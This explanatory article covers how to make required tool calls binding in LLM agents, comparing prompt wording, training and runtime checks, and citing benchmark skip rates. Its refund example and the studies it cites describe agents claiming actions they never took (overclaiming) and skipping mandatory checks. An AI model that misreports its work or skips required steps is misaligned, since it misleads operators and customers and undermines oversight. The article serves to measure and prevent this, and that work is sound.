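# Making mandatory tool calls binding in AI agents: prompt instructions and runtime enforcement

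## Mandatory tool calls and the agent loop

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task, such as looking up an order, editing a file or booking a flight, by operating other software. The model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, that software outside the model carries out. Companies use agents in customer support, programming and office procedures such as travel booking, and give each agent operating rules in ordinary language. Many of these rules forbid something. Others require a particular tool call whenever a stated condition holds, such as logging every refund or checking a customer's identity before opening an account. A call that such a rule requires is a mandatory tool call.

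Operators normally write these rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Models usually make the required call, but not always. Engineers disagree about how to prevent missed calls, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the steps between a customer's question and the agent's answer.

### The loop

The software around the model is the harness. It sends the model its input, runs the tool calls that come back and delivers the reply. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents the same one for agents that run on its Claude models:

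1. The harness assembles the input: the system prompt, a list of the available tools with their argument types, the conversation so far and the user's new message.
2. The model produces an output, which is text, one or more tool calls, or both.
3. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the call and its result to the history.
4. The harness sends the longer history back to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2.
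5. When an output contains text and no tool call, the harness delivers the text to the user and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code extracts the arguments, performs the operation, such as a database query or a payment, and returns the output. The model's input includes the tool's declared format and its results but never the code behind it, so a developer can change what the tool does without changing that input.

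The word "turn" has two meanings here. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, however many tool calls that takes, while Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop. Bolin's meaning suits mandatory calls better, because a rule that ends "before you reply" covers every pass up to the reply.

A few lines of code hold the essentials:

```
history = [system_prompt, customer_message]
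while True:
    output = model(history, tools)
    history.append(output)
    if not output.tool_calls:
        deliver(output.text)
        break
    for call in output.tool_calls:
        history.append(run(call))
```

The system prompt appears in this program once, as part of the model's input. The program tests only whether the output contains a tool call, and never checks the history against the operator's rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the same loop as five transition rules: Infer, Invoke, Execute, Feedback and Terminate. The only condition for Terminate is that the model's output contains text for the user and no tool call.

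Commercial products work this way too. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical", with no hidden model calls for planning, evaluation or completion checking. Providers do rank the text they feed to a model. In OpenAI's interface, every prompt item has a role, and system and developer messages have more weight than user messages. But the model still has to apply that ranking, and no code checks that it did. A rule in the system prompt can affect a run only by making some outputs more likely than others.

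Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends using a hook instead of writing "Every time X, always do Y" in an instruction file when the behaviour has to happen reliably. A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. The advice deserves some weight because Anthropic trains the model and has an incentive to advertise how well it follows instructions.

### A refund and its audit record

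A support agent for an online shop, for example, might have three tools: `verify_identity`, `issue_refund` and `record_refund_audit`. Its system prompt instructs it to call `record_refund_audit` with the order number and the amount after every successful refund, before replying to the customer. This set-up is ordinary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a similar refund task, whose grader requires one call to verify identity, one to process a refund of at most $100 and one to send a confirmation.

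A trace is the ordered record of user messages, model messages, tool calls and tool results in a run. The two traces of the refund agent below end with the same reply to the customer: "I have refunded $42.00 and logged the refund in our records."

| Step | Compliant trace | Non-compliant trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer requests a refund for a broken kettle, order 7731 | Customer requests a refund for a broken kettle, order 7731 |
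| 2 | Call: `verify_identity(order_id="7731")` | Call: `verify_identity(order_id="7731")` |
| 3 | Result: verified | Result: verified |
| 4 | Call: `issue_refund(order_id="7731", amount=42.00)` | Call: `issue_refund(order_id="7731", amount=42.00)` |
| 5 | Result: success | Result: success |
| 6 | Call: `record_refund_audit(order_id="7731", amount=42.00)` | Reply to the customer; the loop ends |
| 7 | Result: recorded | |
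| 8 | Reply to the customer; the loop ends | |

The customer gets the money in both runs and cannot tell them apart. The plain harness does not distinguish them either, because each run ends with text and no tool call. Only the trace or the audit log shows the difference. Anthropic says that a model can describe an action, such as updating a record, but needs a tool to perform it. The company's guide to evaluation illustrates the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may announce a booking when the database holds no reservation.

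This behaviour is known as overclaiming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary hallucination because it can be checked against the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context. In the refund example, the model's input at step 6 was enough to show that no audit call had occurred. The paper also notes that Anthropic's published assessments of its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims" and that OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 list "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding work.

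The false sentence is a separate fault from the missing call. If the agent had written only "I have refunded $42.00", its reply would have been true, but it would still have broken the shop's rule. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) built an in-car assistant that treats the two faults separately. Its harness holds each draft reply until a set of checks has passed. One check extracts the actions that the draft claims, and sends a draft such as "I have closed all windows" back to the model if no window call was made or proposed. Another component computes which actions the policy still requires, regardless of what the draft claims. A shop that installed only the check on claims would catch the false sentence in the trace above, but would miss a required call that the agent skipped without claiming to have made it.

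### Prerequisites and obligations

The refund agent has two ordering rules. The first is a prerequisite, meaning that one call must come before another: the agent must verify identity before it issues a refund. The second is an obligation, meaning that a call must follow a trigger before the turn ends. Here the trigger is a successful refund, which the agent must then record. The distinction matters when writing code to enforce the rules, because breaches of the two become detectable at different times.

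To check a prerequisite, the harness needs only evidence from earlier in the run. When the model proposes `issue_refund`, the harness can search the trace for a successful identity check and, if it finds none, refuse the call before any money moves. Kamath and colleagues describe a retail support benchmark task in which a customer asks to return a digital camera. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a second LLM that judges conduct against written policies, fetched the order details without authenticating the customer and then disclosed them. Kamath and colleagues' own system encodes the policy as a "before" rule, which lets the lookup run only if an earlier call has identified the user and that user owns the order.

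A check cannot catch a missed obligation partway through a run. At step 5, the audit record is missing from both the compliant and the non-compliant trace. The two are identical up to that point, so any check on the history must pass both or fail both. The model's next call might be another identity check or a second refund, and the audit record could still come after it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) faces the same problem with its rule that a citation must eventually follow every search. Because no partial trace can show that this rule has been broken, the paper's runtime checker, which examines each call before it runs, leaves rules of this type to be scored after the run has finished.

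Prerequisites alone also allow an agent to do nothing. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking. An agent that checks the distance and then stops follows this rule but leaves the traveller without a ticket. *MENTOR* therefore adds a requirement that a booking must eventually succeed, which it calls an "open duty" until it is met. While any duty is open, the system refuses the call that ends the run, up to a preset limit on the number of calls. Kamath and colleagues' system also checks whether a run may end, which it does when the model produces text instead of a tool call. If the trace may not stop there, the system ends the run with an error and withholds the text.

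The refund rule makes this approach easy to apply because it includes a deadline. If the harness treats the reply as an action, the obligation becomes a prerequisite for replying, so the agent can't send a final response until every successful refund has its record. The natural place to enforce the rule is therefore the final response, using code called an end-of-turn check. GitHub already ships a narrow version. When Copilot runs unattended and the loop ends without a call to `task_complete`, the harness inserts a message telling the model that the task is not yet marked complete, and the loop starts again. The harness doesn't do this in ordinary chat, and this mechanism doesn't check an operator's own rules in either mode.

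A harness can catch some missing calls earlier. It could reject a second refund until the first has been recorded, which would help in long conversations but would miss an unrecorded last refund in each. For one class of duty, Bouchekir and colleagues catch the omission before any call runs. Their example policy requires the car to close any window open more than 20% when the air conditioning goes on. If the model proposes switching it on while the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the harness returns the draft along with the two missing calls to close windows. This works because all three calls can be sent together, whereas a record of a *successful* refund has to wait for the payment system's response.

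Other obligations fall due before the final response, so checking them there is too late. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) consider a compliance officer who must log access to a regulated dataset within 60 seconds. An agent under that rule could work for ten minutes before replying, and a check on the reply would find the breach nine minutes after it happened. In their approach, the policy engine registers an obligation with a deadline when it allows the access, and a missed deadline triggers an escalation. They also point out that Rego and Cedar, two widely used access-policy languages, can specify whether an action is allowed but have no native construct for a duty that follows from it. That may help explain why so much existing enforcement software handles prerequisites and leaves obligations to the prompt.

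A run can also end without a reply, because Anthropic lets developers cap the number of passes through the loop, and a run that hits the cap stops with an error. If the refund went through on the last permitted pass, the tool call it requires has not been made, and there is no response to withhold. An operator who wants the rule to hold in every case has to check those runs too.

Even in the simple case, the check has to read results as well as calls. A failed refund does not require an audit call, and an audit call that returned an error does not meet the requirement. The check also has to compare arguments, because each refund needs its own record and a record for order 7731 does not cover order 7732.

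### Where a rule can act

Between the operator's intention and the customer's screen there are six points at which a rule about tool calls can take effect.

- In the prompt, the operator states the rule, and the model processes it along with everything else in its input.
- In training, the developer rewards runs that follow the rules. Elkoussy and Perez turn their compliance score into a reward for a small open model.
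- During generation, software alters which word fragments the model can produce next. Anand and colleagues can set the probability of forbidden calls to zero and raise that of calls which advance an open duty. Forced tool choice, an API setting that makes the model's next output a tool call, or one named call, belongs here too.
- Before a call runs, a pre-execution gate allows or rejects it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use small Python functions that examine a call's arguments and the state of the database.
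- Inside the tool, the developer can rewrite `issue_refund` so that it creates the audit record itself. A hook that fires after the tool returns has much the same effect, and Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that should not depend on the model choosing to run them.
- Before the response leaves, an end-of-turn check compares the trace with the rules.

The dispute over mandatory calls is about which of these points to rely on most. One approach leaves the choice to the model and improves the instructions or training until it seldom skips a call. Another removes the choice by having code make the required call or force the model to make it. The third doesn't constrain the model's choices in advance, but checks the trace at runtime and blocks, retries or escalates when a required call is missing.

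## The case for instructing and training the model

Leaving the choice to the model takes the least work, and for some rules it is hard to avoid. Suppose the online shop requires the agent to call `file_safety_report` whenever a customer describes an injury or a near miss. One customer writes that the kettle "went off like a firework". Another mentions that her son now refuses to make tea. No programmer can list every such phrasing in advance, but a language model can usually recognise that these messages point to an injury or a near miss. The shop could have a second model screen messages and pass its verdict to an enforcement rule, but that model would also be following a written instruction and could miss the same cases.

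Written rules are also easy to change, and they can express a purpose. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its system prompt used to instruct the model to write no code comments by default, because earlier models got many comments wrong. The rule worked poorly for users who wanted documentation and for complicated code that needed a long explanation. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the comment density and style of the surrounding code. That instruction takes one line to write but would be very hard to check with a program.

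An operator who relies on instructions benefits from each better model without rewriting anything. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as stronger at general instruction following than the company's previous models. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. That result offers limited support for relying on instructions, because a coding evaluation scores the finished work, and skipping a required log entry may not lower the score.

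A faulty check can also withhold a correct reply, which an instruction cannot do. For example, if the check compares the number 42 with the text "42.00" and finds no match, the customer is left waiting for a reply that broke no rule. Instructions can cause a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can cause unnecessary approval requests, and unclear guidance in an instruction file can make GPT-6 Astra stop work early.

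### Wording the rule

The simplest technique is to put the trigger and the call in the same sentence. "When `issue_refund` returns success, call `record_refund_audit` with the same order number and amount before you reply" leaves the model much less to infer than "Keep accurate records of refunds", which doesn't specify which tool to use or when. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, similarly notes that Claude sometimes only suggests changes when a user writes "can you suggest some changes", but makes the edit when the user writes "change this function". Anthropic also recommends numbered steps when order or completeness matters.

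Giving the reason for a rule helps the model apply it to cases that the rule doesn't mention. Anthropic says, for example, that a ban on ellipses works better when the prompt explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud. The shop could add that its finance team compares the audit log with bank payments every night. The model would then have a reason to log a partial refund or a store credit as well.

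Operators often add emphasis instead, which can backfire on recent models. Anthropic warns that prompts written to stop older models from neglecting a tool may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it too often. It suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". Overusing an audit-logging tool would create duplicate records, or records of refunds that failed.

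A rule about a tool can also go in the tool's description, which the harness sends to the model with the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic now puts instructions on tool use there instead of in Claude Code's system prompt. The likely advantage is that the rule is next to the action it governs. When one tool call makes another mandatory, this favours putting the rule in the first tool's description. For example, the description of `issue_refund` is highly relevant when the model is composing a refund call, so a sentence there about the audit record has a good chance of affecting the next step. Placement matters even more when the harness loads tool definitions on demand, as Claude Code does for some tools, because the agent has to search for such a tool before its full definition enters the input. An audit rule that appears only in the description of an audit tool has no effect if the agent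 never loads that tool.

Much of the current advice is to delete text from prompts. In transcripts of its own staff's work, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user and instruction files had each contributed rules. Claude could generally infer the user's intent, but needed more careful reasoning to do so. OpenAI reports that in a sample of internal coding-agent runs, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. Neither company reports how often agents skipped required calls before and after the cuts, so the case for applying this advice to mandatory calls relies on analogy.

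Some conflicts are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers a block of text for keeping the model within the scope of a request. Under that block, if the task didn't call for documentation, the model should suggest it at the end instead of writing it. A customer who asks for a refund doesn't ask for an audit record, so a shop that pasted this block in beside its refund rule might weaken the rule. OpenAI recommends auditing every instruction file that the agent can read and stating which source takes precedence.

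### Placing the reminder near the decision

In a long conversation, thousands of words of messages and tool results can come between the system prompt and the point where the rule applies. Anthropic says earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of the input than at the start. Claude Code's prompt therefore repeated some instructions, but Anthropic has since deleted the duplicates. OpenAI also advises stating each instruction once.

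Long runs may still need reminders. Pydantic, which publishes software for building agents, describes "instruction fade": after many rounds of tool use, the model progressively ignores guidance from the start of the run. Pydantic's harness can restate a rule at fixed intervals or when code detects a certain condition. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that text in the top-level instructions field now comes after the rest of the input, so an operator can use that field to keep an important rule close to the model's next decision. Standing rules can cost less to reprocess if they go in a message at the very beginning, where OpenAI can cache them.

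For an obligation, the best-timed reminder arrives with the result of the triggering call. The shop's developer could make `issue_refund` return this:

```
{
  "status": "success",
  "order_id": "7731",
  "amount": 42.00,
  "reminder": "Before replying, call record_refund_audit
               for order 7731, amount 42.00."
}
```

The model receives the reminder only after a refund has succeeded, immediately before it chooses its next step, and with the right arguments filled in, so it doesn't have to remember the rule, recognise the trigger or look up the amount. Anthropic documents two related methods for Claude Fable 5.1, using the example of a reminder to request independent tool calls together. The harness can add a text block after the tool result, or append a system message that expires at the next user message. The harness adds a fresh copy of the expiring message after each round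 of tool results, and the model receives only the newest one. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude can fold new input placed after a tool result into its current work instead of treating it as a fresh request.

With this technique, code determines when the reminder appears and the model determines whether to act on it. The technique lacks one advantage of instructions, because someone has to write code to detect the trigger. It also works only for triggers that code can detect, so it wouldn't help with the safety report.

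Both companies also suggest prompts for a last check before the model ends its turn, but neither prompt quite fits an audit rule. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 instructs the model to reread its last paragraph and carry out any work it has only promised. This would catch "I'll log the refund now", but not a reply that never mentions the log. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-6.2 asks for a check against what the user requested, but the customer didn't request an audit record. The shop would need its own wording, such as "Before replying, confirm that every successful refund has a matching audit result".

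### Microsoft's code words

Few of these recommendations come with a count of how often models complied. Anthropic says a short prompt can raise Claude's already high rate of making independent calls in parallel to "about 100 percent", but doesn't give the number of trials. Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) gives a count for a related problem, in which the agent makes the call but changes its arguments.

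Microsoft's engineers wanted to measure how the number of documents returned by a search tool affected their system's results, so their prompt stated that the agent MUST call the tool with `"top": 9`. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, used that value in 68.4% of 1,135 calls. The engineers saw similar problems with several OpenAI models, up to GPT-5-mini. They suspected that the model had learned what a parameter such as `top` does and was adjusting it to suit the query.

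The new prompt removed the meaning from the required value by asking for `"code": "dinosaur"` without explaining the word. A service between the agent and the search engine looked up the complete configuration for "dinosaur", which was nine results, a threshold of 0.3 and vector search. "Caterpillar" stood for a different configuration with 18 results. Adherence rose to 100% over 1,135 calls and stayed there through dozens of further experiments.

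Zero failures in 1,135 independent trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.26%, at 95% confidence. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the comparison changed both the argument's name and its value, and Microsoft never tested a code with a recognisable meaning, such as "top-k=9".

The shop could apply the method to the contents of its audit records. If `issue_refund` returned an opaque receipt code, `record_refund_audit` could take that code as its only argument and look up the order and amount itself. The model could then no longer round the amount or record the wrong order, although it could still omit the call. Much of the gain would come from leaving the model less to decide. Microsoft's engineers likewise would ideally not expose such parameters to the agent at all, and they recommend fixing them on the server in production.

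### Training on compliance

A developer who controls the model's weights can go further than prompting by training the model with rewards for following procedures. Elkoussy and Perez did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, 16 in this experiment, and scores each attempt. It then compares each score with the others in its group:

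advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 12 of 16 refund runs include the audit call and score 1, while the other four score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each compliant run gets an advantage of +0.58 and each non-compliant run gets −1.73. The model learns from the differences in score between its own runs, so it doesn't need an example of a correct run to copy.

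In Elkoussy and Perez's experiment, half of each run's reward was for compliance, the weighted share of procedural rules that the run satisfied. A quarter was for the correct final answer, and a quarter was for closeness to a reference sequence of calls. Closeness was calculated as e^(−d), where d is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Omitting one call from an otherwise perfect run makes d equal to 1 and lowers the total reward by about 0.16, before counting any loss of compliance.

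The training set had 300 examples built from 15 procedural patterns, each requiring three to seven calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names such as `tool_a`, so the model could not guess the procedure from the names. Training took about 317 hours on one desktop-sized machine. The table gives results for the model before and after training.

| Test set | Tasks | Correct answers | Mean compliance score |
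|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns absent from training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On the unseen patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points, from three correct answers to 18 out of 39, and compliance rose by 17.5 points. This suggests that the model learned something about following procedures in general, although 39 tasks is a small sample. Training also made a small model competitive with some much larger ones. On the full benchmark, the untrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 0.735, although the best untrained model reached 0.909.

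The experiment is weaker evidence about mandatory calls specifically. A mean compliance score of 0.803 doesn't show how many runs satisfied every rule, which an operator with a strict duty needs to know. The tasks also differ from the refund case, where the audit record is only a side duty. In the experiment, each prompt described a procedure that was the whole task, such as adding up tool results until they reached a target. Elkoussy and Perez tested only one base model and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to larger models or real tools.

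One pattern, which combined nested loops with branching, stayed at 0% correct answers after training. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward gives the model nothing to learn from when it cannot produce even a partial solution. GRPO has a similar weakness when nearly every run complies. If a model skips the audit call once in 1,000 refunds, only about 1.6% of 16-run groups will contain a skip. In the other groups, every run makes the call, so training has no difference between runs to learn from. Such training should therefore reduce a high skip rate much more easily than it can eliminate a low one, unless developers seek out the situations where skips occur.

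### Training a model to repair its calls

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, trained models to recover from bad calls. They took correct multi-step runs and damaged one call in each by swapping in the next step's call, repeating an earlier call, replacing the intended tool with another or corrupting the arguments. An LLM then wrote the error message the tool might have returned. For each damaged run, the training data contained a short diagnosis of the mistake, edited by human annotators, followed by the original correct call. Two annotators spent 18 days on about 5,000 runs.

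The reward compared the model's diagnosis, calls and final message with the reference. Tool names and arguments had to match exactly, and the model received a separate penalty if it made no call when the reference contained one. Su and colleagues optimized this reward with a variant of GRPO, using four attempts per task.

They also compared training with prompting on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. With no help, it repaired 0.7% of about 1,000 damaged runs on the first attempt. A prompt asking it to reflect raised this to 1.5%, training it to imitate the reference answers to 3.2%, and reinforcement learning to 4.7%. When the model had five attempts and needed only one success, it repaired 12.6% with the prompt and 26.4% with reinforcement learning. Training clearly beat prompting, but the first-attempt rate, which is the relevant one for an operator, remained very low. Qwen3-4B did best on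 the first attempt, rising from 9.6% to 14.9%. The models were small, and the test consisted entirely of failures.

One kind of damage is called "missing call", but Su and colleagues created these cases by replacing the right tool with a wrong one and forcing an error, so the model always had an error message to respond to. When the refund agent skips its audit call, it gets no error message. A model trained this way might recover well once a harness had rejected its reply for lack of an audit record, which would make the training a useful complement to runtime checks. However, training on these cases is not evidence that the model would notice the omission unaided.

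### What skip rate is tolerable

No combination of these techniques guarantees a call. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes model output as non-deterministic and prompting as "a mix of art and science". Anyone arguing for instructions and training therefore has to show that the remaining skip rate, the share of required calls that the agent does not make, is tolerable for the rule in question.

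Whether instructions and training are enough depends on the number of cases and the harm a missed call can do. If a shop issues 2,000 refunds a month and the agent skips 0.5% of its audit calls, ten refunds a month go unrecorded. The finance team would find them in its nightly comparison with bank payments, and someone could add the records the next morning. For many shops this would be good enough. If the agent skipped identity checks at the same rate, ten refunds a month would go to people whose identity nobody had verified, and the shop might not get the money back. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its advice on payments. It supplies a detailed block of instructions for agents that handle money, notes that the block "doesn't enforce anything", and recommends that a person approve each call to any tool that can move money.

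Showing that a skip rate is low takes many trials. If an agent makes the required call in all 300 independent test cases, the true skip rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 cases without a miss, and they would have to resemble its real conversations. Settings also affect how often a model calls tools. At low effort, a setting that reduces cost and thinking, Claude Fable 5.1 calls search tools less often than its predecessor and answers from memory more often. Anthropic advises operators to treat a technique it names for one model as measured only on that model, so a shop that switches to a better model must rerun its tests before relying on the improvement.

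## How often instructed agents skip required calls, and why

The case for instructions and training depends on how often models skip required calls. Several research groups published relevant measurements in 2026, but most count failed checks, unsupported actions or failed tasks rather than skipped calls themselves, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Single questions

The cleanest figures come from *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), which tested 19 models on 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each question required a lookup with one of nine tools and was asked separately, so models could not lose track of the instructions over a long conversation. The instructions were explicit. The finance prompt, for example, requires the model to call the relevant tool for any specific value, such as a share price, and adds "Do not answer from memory."

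The tools returned invented values that differed from what a model had probably learned in training. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the price in older data was about $180, so an answer of $180 would show that the model had ignored the result. Another 250 control questions, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, needed no tool.

Skip rates ranged from 11.8% to 28.5%. The table gives a selection.

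| Model | Skipped a required lookup | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 0.0% |

The two Llama models called tools on most of the control questions but still missed more than a fifth of the required lookups. Making a model call tools more often therefore does not guarantee that it will make the right call. The scoring may partly explain this result, because the two LLM judges that helped label the answers counted a call to the wrong tool as a skip. They also counted refusals and calls that the model wrote as ordinary text, which the harness never ran. The skip rates for all 19 models therefore include some failures other than silently omitting a call.

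Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls on these questions, but in several cases they gave a plausible value and credited a tool by name. The software that extracts tool calls from model output may have lost some calls from one of them, Mistral-7B. A call can therefore go missing because of a fault in the harness, which changing the instructions would not fix.

A forum post by Fathoms, *How to enforce tool (Website Data Store) use in Conversational Agent?*, describes a similar problem with a website assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions marked a search of the site as "MANDATORY" before every answer, but it answered roughly 5–10% of questions without searching, often inventing web and email addresses. That rate is one developer's estimate, and the post gives no count to support it.

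The strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models in Soni's ranking were GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind those companies' current best. The results show that a plain instruction in a short context can fail often on models of that class, but they don't include a failure rate for the newest models.

### From one call to a whole run

A skip rate for single calls understates the problem for procedures that need several. Suppose an agent makes each required call 98% of the time and its skips are independent. The probability that it makes all ten calls in a procedure is

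0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of runs would be missing at least one. With 20 calls, the share of complete runs falls to 67%. To complete all ten calls in 99% of runs, the agent would have to make each one about 99.9% of the time.

The 82% figure assumes that skips are independent, which may not be true in practice. If all the skips fell in the same 2% of runs, the other 98% would be complete. If no run contained more than one skip, only 80% of runs would be complete. So 82% is close to the worst case for a 98% rate, and an operator whose skips cluster in a few difficult conversations would see more complete runs.

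Researchers measure consistency across repeated runs with pass^k, the probability that all of k independent runs of the same task succeed. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about pass@k, but a shop serves each customer once and needs every run to work. If a task succeeded in α of n test runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

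pass^k = C(α, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a pass^2 of 60% (6/10) and a pass^5 of zero. Benchmarks average these figures over all their tasks. For the ten-call procedure above, with an 82% chance of success in each run, pass^5 would be about 36%.

### Missing calls in longer procedures

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance with longer written procedures. Its 285 tasks cover six domains: airline, retail and telecom support, office purchasing and travel, airline cabin safety, and the doctor's job in a video game. For each task, an LLM wrote a scenario and a set of checks on the trace, such as "this call must appear" or "this call must come before that one". It separately wrote a formal model of the same part of the manual.

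A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, then looked for traces on which the checks and the formal model disagreed. An LLM fixed the disagreements in up to five rounds, and the researchers inspected the remaining tasks by hand. Code could then score the agents' runs without using an LLM to judge them.

Six models attempted every task five times, and their runs failed 10,895 checks in total:

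| Reason the check failed | Share |
|---|---|
| A required call never appeared | 58% |
| The call that an ordering rule refers to never appeared | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The right calls appeared in the wrong order | 2% |
| None of several acceptable alternatives appeared | 1% |

The first two rows make up 76% of the failures. This isn't a skip rate, because it leaves out the checks that agents passed, and a single omission can fail several checks. The 58% also includes calls made with the wrong arguments. Even so, agents very rarely made the right calls in the wrong order, so the main problem was getting the calls made at all.

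Most of the missing calls were lookups. In the retail tasks, agents failed to fetch item details 615 times and order details 357 times. In the purchasing tasks, they omitted the inventory check 449 times. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order and pay the difference by card. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6, an open model with 36 billion parameters, made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer change, and correctly altered nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it in all five attempts.

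Qwen3.6 averaged 4.1 lookups in its successful runs on the retail tasks, compared with 1.8 to 2.6 for the other models. Anand and colleagues suggest that developers could prompt or train smaller models to do the same, but they didn't test this. All six models were small or inexpensive, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about the best models available in 2026.

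### Missing calls behind a correct result

An agent can skip a required lookup and still reach the right outcome. For example, an agent that refunds an order without checking whether it qualifies still gets the right result if the order qualifies. Many benchmarks score only the outcome, so they count such a run as a success.

Agents can easily skip a required call on τ²-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an LLM plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Some of its tools are policy-permissive, meaning that they execute any well-formed call, even one that the operator's rules forbid. A skipped check therefore produces no error message. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that 78% of observed failures on the airline tasks left the database in the wrong state even though the transcript looked clean.

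In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) checked 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for broken procedures. Their tool, AgentPex, uses an LLM to extract rules from the system prompt and judge each run against them. Claude broke at least one procedure in 48 (83%) of 58 runs with a perfect benchmark score.

That percentage overstates the problem for mandatory calls. In 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the airline's rules forbid but which often does no harm. Missing calls were less common. AgentPex recorded 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, 30 in which Claude didn't verify a change afterwards, and 7 in which o4-mini changed an account without authenticating the customer.

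Some of these steps may not have been mandatory. In the example that Sharma and colleagues describe in detail, Claude cancelled two duplicate bookings and didn't fetch them again to confirm. That check came from a plan that AgentPex predicted for the task. The word "willful" in the title also goes beyond the evidence, because a trace records what an agent did, not whether it meant to disobey. All three models date from 2024 or 2025.

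*PolicyGuide* (2026) gives a narrower and more useful figure, covering only runs that reached the correct outcome. In those runs, a plain agent with no enforcement skipped at least one lookup required by the policy before 25.4% of its changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. The requirements came from guard code for the policy, so a mistake in that code would distort the rates. Still, the figures suggest that an operator who monitors only outcomes could miss many skipped checks.

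### Results on stronger models

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each model in two harnesses, its maker's own coding agent and a simple one shared by all models. In 86 cases, the agent only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In another 131, it had to use live tools in a simulated system to investigate and then carry out one action, such as a refund.

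| Model and harness | Correct judgement on paper | Success in live single-action cases | Acted before completing the required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 96.5% | 54.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shared harness | 94.2% | 47.3% | 50.4% |

The last column covers only runs where the agent attempted the action. When the agent had completed the checks first, these four combinations succeeded 95–100% of the time. The models could therefore carry out the action correctly, and most failures came from incomplete investigation beforehand.

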